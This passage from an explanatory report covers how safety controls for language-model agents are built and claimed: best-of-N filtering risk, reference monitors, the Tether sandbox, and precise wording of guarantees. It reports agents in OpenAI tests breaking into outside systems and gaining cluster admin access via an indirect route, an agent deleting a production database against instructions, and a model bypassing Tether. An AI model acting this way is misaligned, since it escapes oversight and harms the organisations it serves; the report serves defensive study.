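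Suppose 1 percent of the model's answers are unsafe, get past the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of these is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. Although the filter's accuracy stays the same, this probability rises from 1 percent with one candidate to 63 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 500.

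Their general bound works for any quality score t. Let a be the probability that an answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Then:

probability of an unsafe result ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The right-hand side is the probability that no safe answer scores above t and at least one unsafe answer does. This probability depends on whether safe or unsafe answers get the very highest scores, which the filter's average accuracy doesn't measure.

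The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from a small Qwen model, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier to judge the results. With one quality model, the share of unsafe results rose from 9.1 percent for a single answer to 13.4 percent for 256. With another, it fell to 6.8 percent. In most of the unsafe cases, a safe answer had also passed the filter but scored lower on quality.

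A company that relies on a learned filter can avoid this problem by returning the first answer that passes, or a random one that passes. The share of unsafe results then stays at the filter's error rate, however many answers the model writes. Wachi and colleagues propose a compromise that favours high-scoring answers, but only to a limited degree. This caps the risk for any N, though with the second quality model it gave 8.7 percent unsafe results, more than picking the top score did. A company that does pick the highest-scoring answer should run its safety tests with the same N it uses for customers.

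### Refusing the action itself

Rules 2 and 3 are about actions, so the company can enforce them without relying on the model's text. It can give the assistant a database account without write permission and have the refund service look up the approval before it pays.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and places a "reference monitor" between the model and everything it can affect. The monitor checks each request against a written policy, so it blocks a forbidden action whether an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal led the model to attempt it. The company can also analyse the policy and tighten it without losing any earlier protection.

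The guarantee requires the monitor to check every route to a protected resource, including indirect ones. In internal tests at OpenAI, agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service could make outside requests for them. The agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The written policy can also be flawed. The programming agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted a harmless-looking one that could also send data to an outside server.

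In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) suggests deciding which rules belong at this boundary by asking whether each rule is strict or fuzzy, and whether its enforcement is hard (deterministic) or soft (dependent on a model's judgment). She warns mainly about strict rules with soft enforcement, which she calls "Pretty Please" policies. In one case, an agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly prohibited any changes. Using a second language model as the gatekeeper is also soft enforcement, and she cites an attack that defeated three such systems.

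Under this scheme, rules 1 to 3 should have hard enforcement, but rule 4 can currently have only soft enforcement. Baracaldo also recommends keeping the policy separate from the application's code and logging refusals with agreed error codes. The company could then distinguish a refund that the policy blocked from one that failed because a server was down.

Agent-C could check refund calls because their inputs are explicit, but an agent that runs its own scripts is harder to control, since nobody can reliably tell from a script's text what it will do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, solve this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system:

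1. Tether records the command's calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests.
2. From these records it infers simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one".
3. It checks the actions against the policy and updates a label for each file. If the agent copies a sensitive file into a report, the report becomes sensitive too.
4. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the changes real and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

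The same upload command can therefore pass before the copy and fail after it. On two sets of recorded programming tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope but also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). A language model given the same policy in its instructions caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

By the rule of three, 344 clean results support a miss rate below about 0.9 percent for attacks of this kind. That bound may be too low, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also had a Gemini model try to bypass Tether. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. The early successes came from gaps in how Tether traced commands, and the proofs about the policy language don't cover that tracing.

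Sistla and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that their policy of 24 rules has seven general properties, such as never letting secret data leave the machine. The proofs assume that Tether infers the actions correctly and that someone has labelled the right files as secret. The main test did not cover background processes or database queries, though a stricter policy can block them altogether. Tether can't stop an agent from writing malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, because the edit is permitted and only the code's meaning is wrong. For the same reason, no check at the tool boundary can enforce rule 4 when the harm is in the answer's text.

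### Wording the claim

A claim about a control should name the property, the mechanism, the assumptions, the adversary and the error that remains. Leaving one of these out can turn a true statement into a false one, as in this sentence from XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, a page of documentation for a masking engine:

| Overclaim | Corrected form |
|---|---|
| "we can guarantee that the entire generation adheres to the specified structure" | Every output that ends with the end-of-sequence token fits the grammar that the engine built from the schema, provided that its masks are exact and apply at every step. This holds for any prompt. An output that the length limit cuts off may not fit, the grammar may differ from the schema, and an output that fits may still be wrong or harmful. |

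The property also has to be specific. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, for example, distinguishes a mode that ensures valid JSON from one that also ensures the JSON follows a given schema.

The hypothetical company could make the following claims for its four rules. The test results in the last one are invented.

1. No answer contains the letters of "bluefin" in a row, in any mix of capitals. An automaton masks every token that would complete them. We assume that the mask runs on every answer, uses the deployed model's vocabulary, and has no faults that our tests missed. The claim holds for any customer and any prompt. It doesn't cover "Blue fin", translations or descriptions of the project.
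2. Every query that reaches the database belongs to our read-only grammar, and the assistant's account has no permission to write. We assume that the masks meet GRID's preconditions, that our software runs only finished queries, that we have checked every function a query can call, and that the assistant has no other route to the database. The claim holds whatever a customer or the model attempts, but not against someone who can change the grammar or the account. A query may still return the wrong records.
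3. The refund service pays only if our records contain an unused approval for that order at the moment of payment. We assume that only managers can enter approvals and that every refund goes through this service. The claim holds against customers and the model, but not against a dishonest manager. A manager can also approve a refund by mistake.
4. A learned filter makes dangerous instructions less likely. In 3,000 independent conversations, sampled from last month's ordinary requests, reviewers found no answer that contained them. This supports a rate below 0.1 percent for such requests, with 95 percent confidence, if the reviewers overlooked nothing and the model, filter and requests stay the same. Testers who knew how the filter works obtained dangerous instructions in 6 of 200 attempts. We claim no upper limit on what a determined attacker can obtain.
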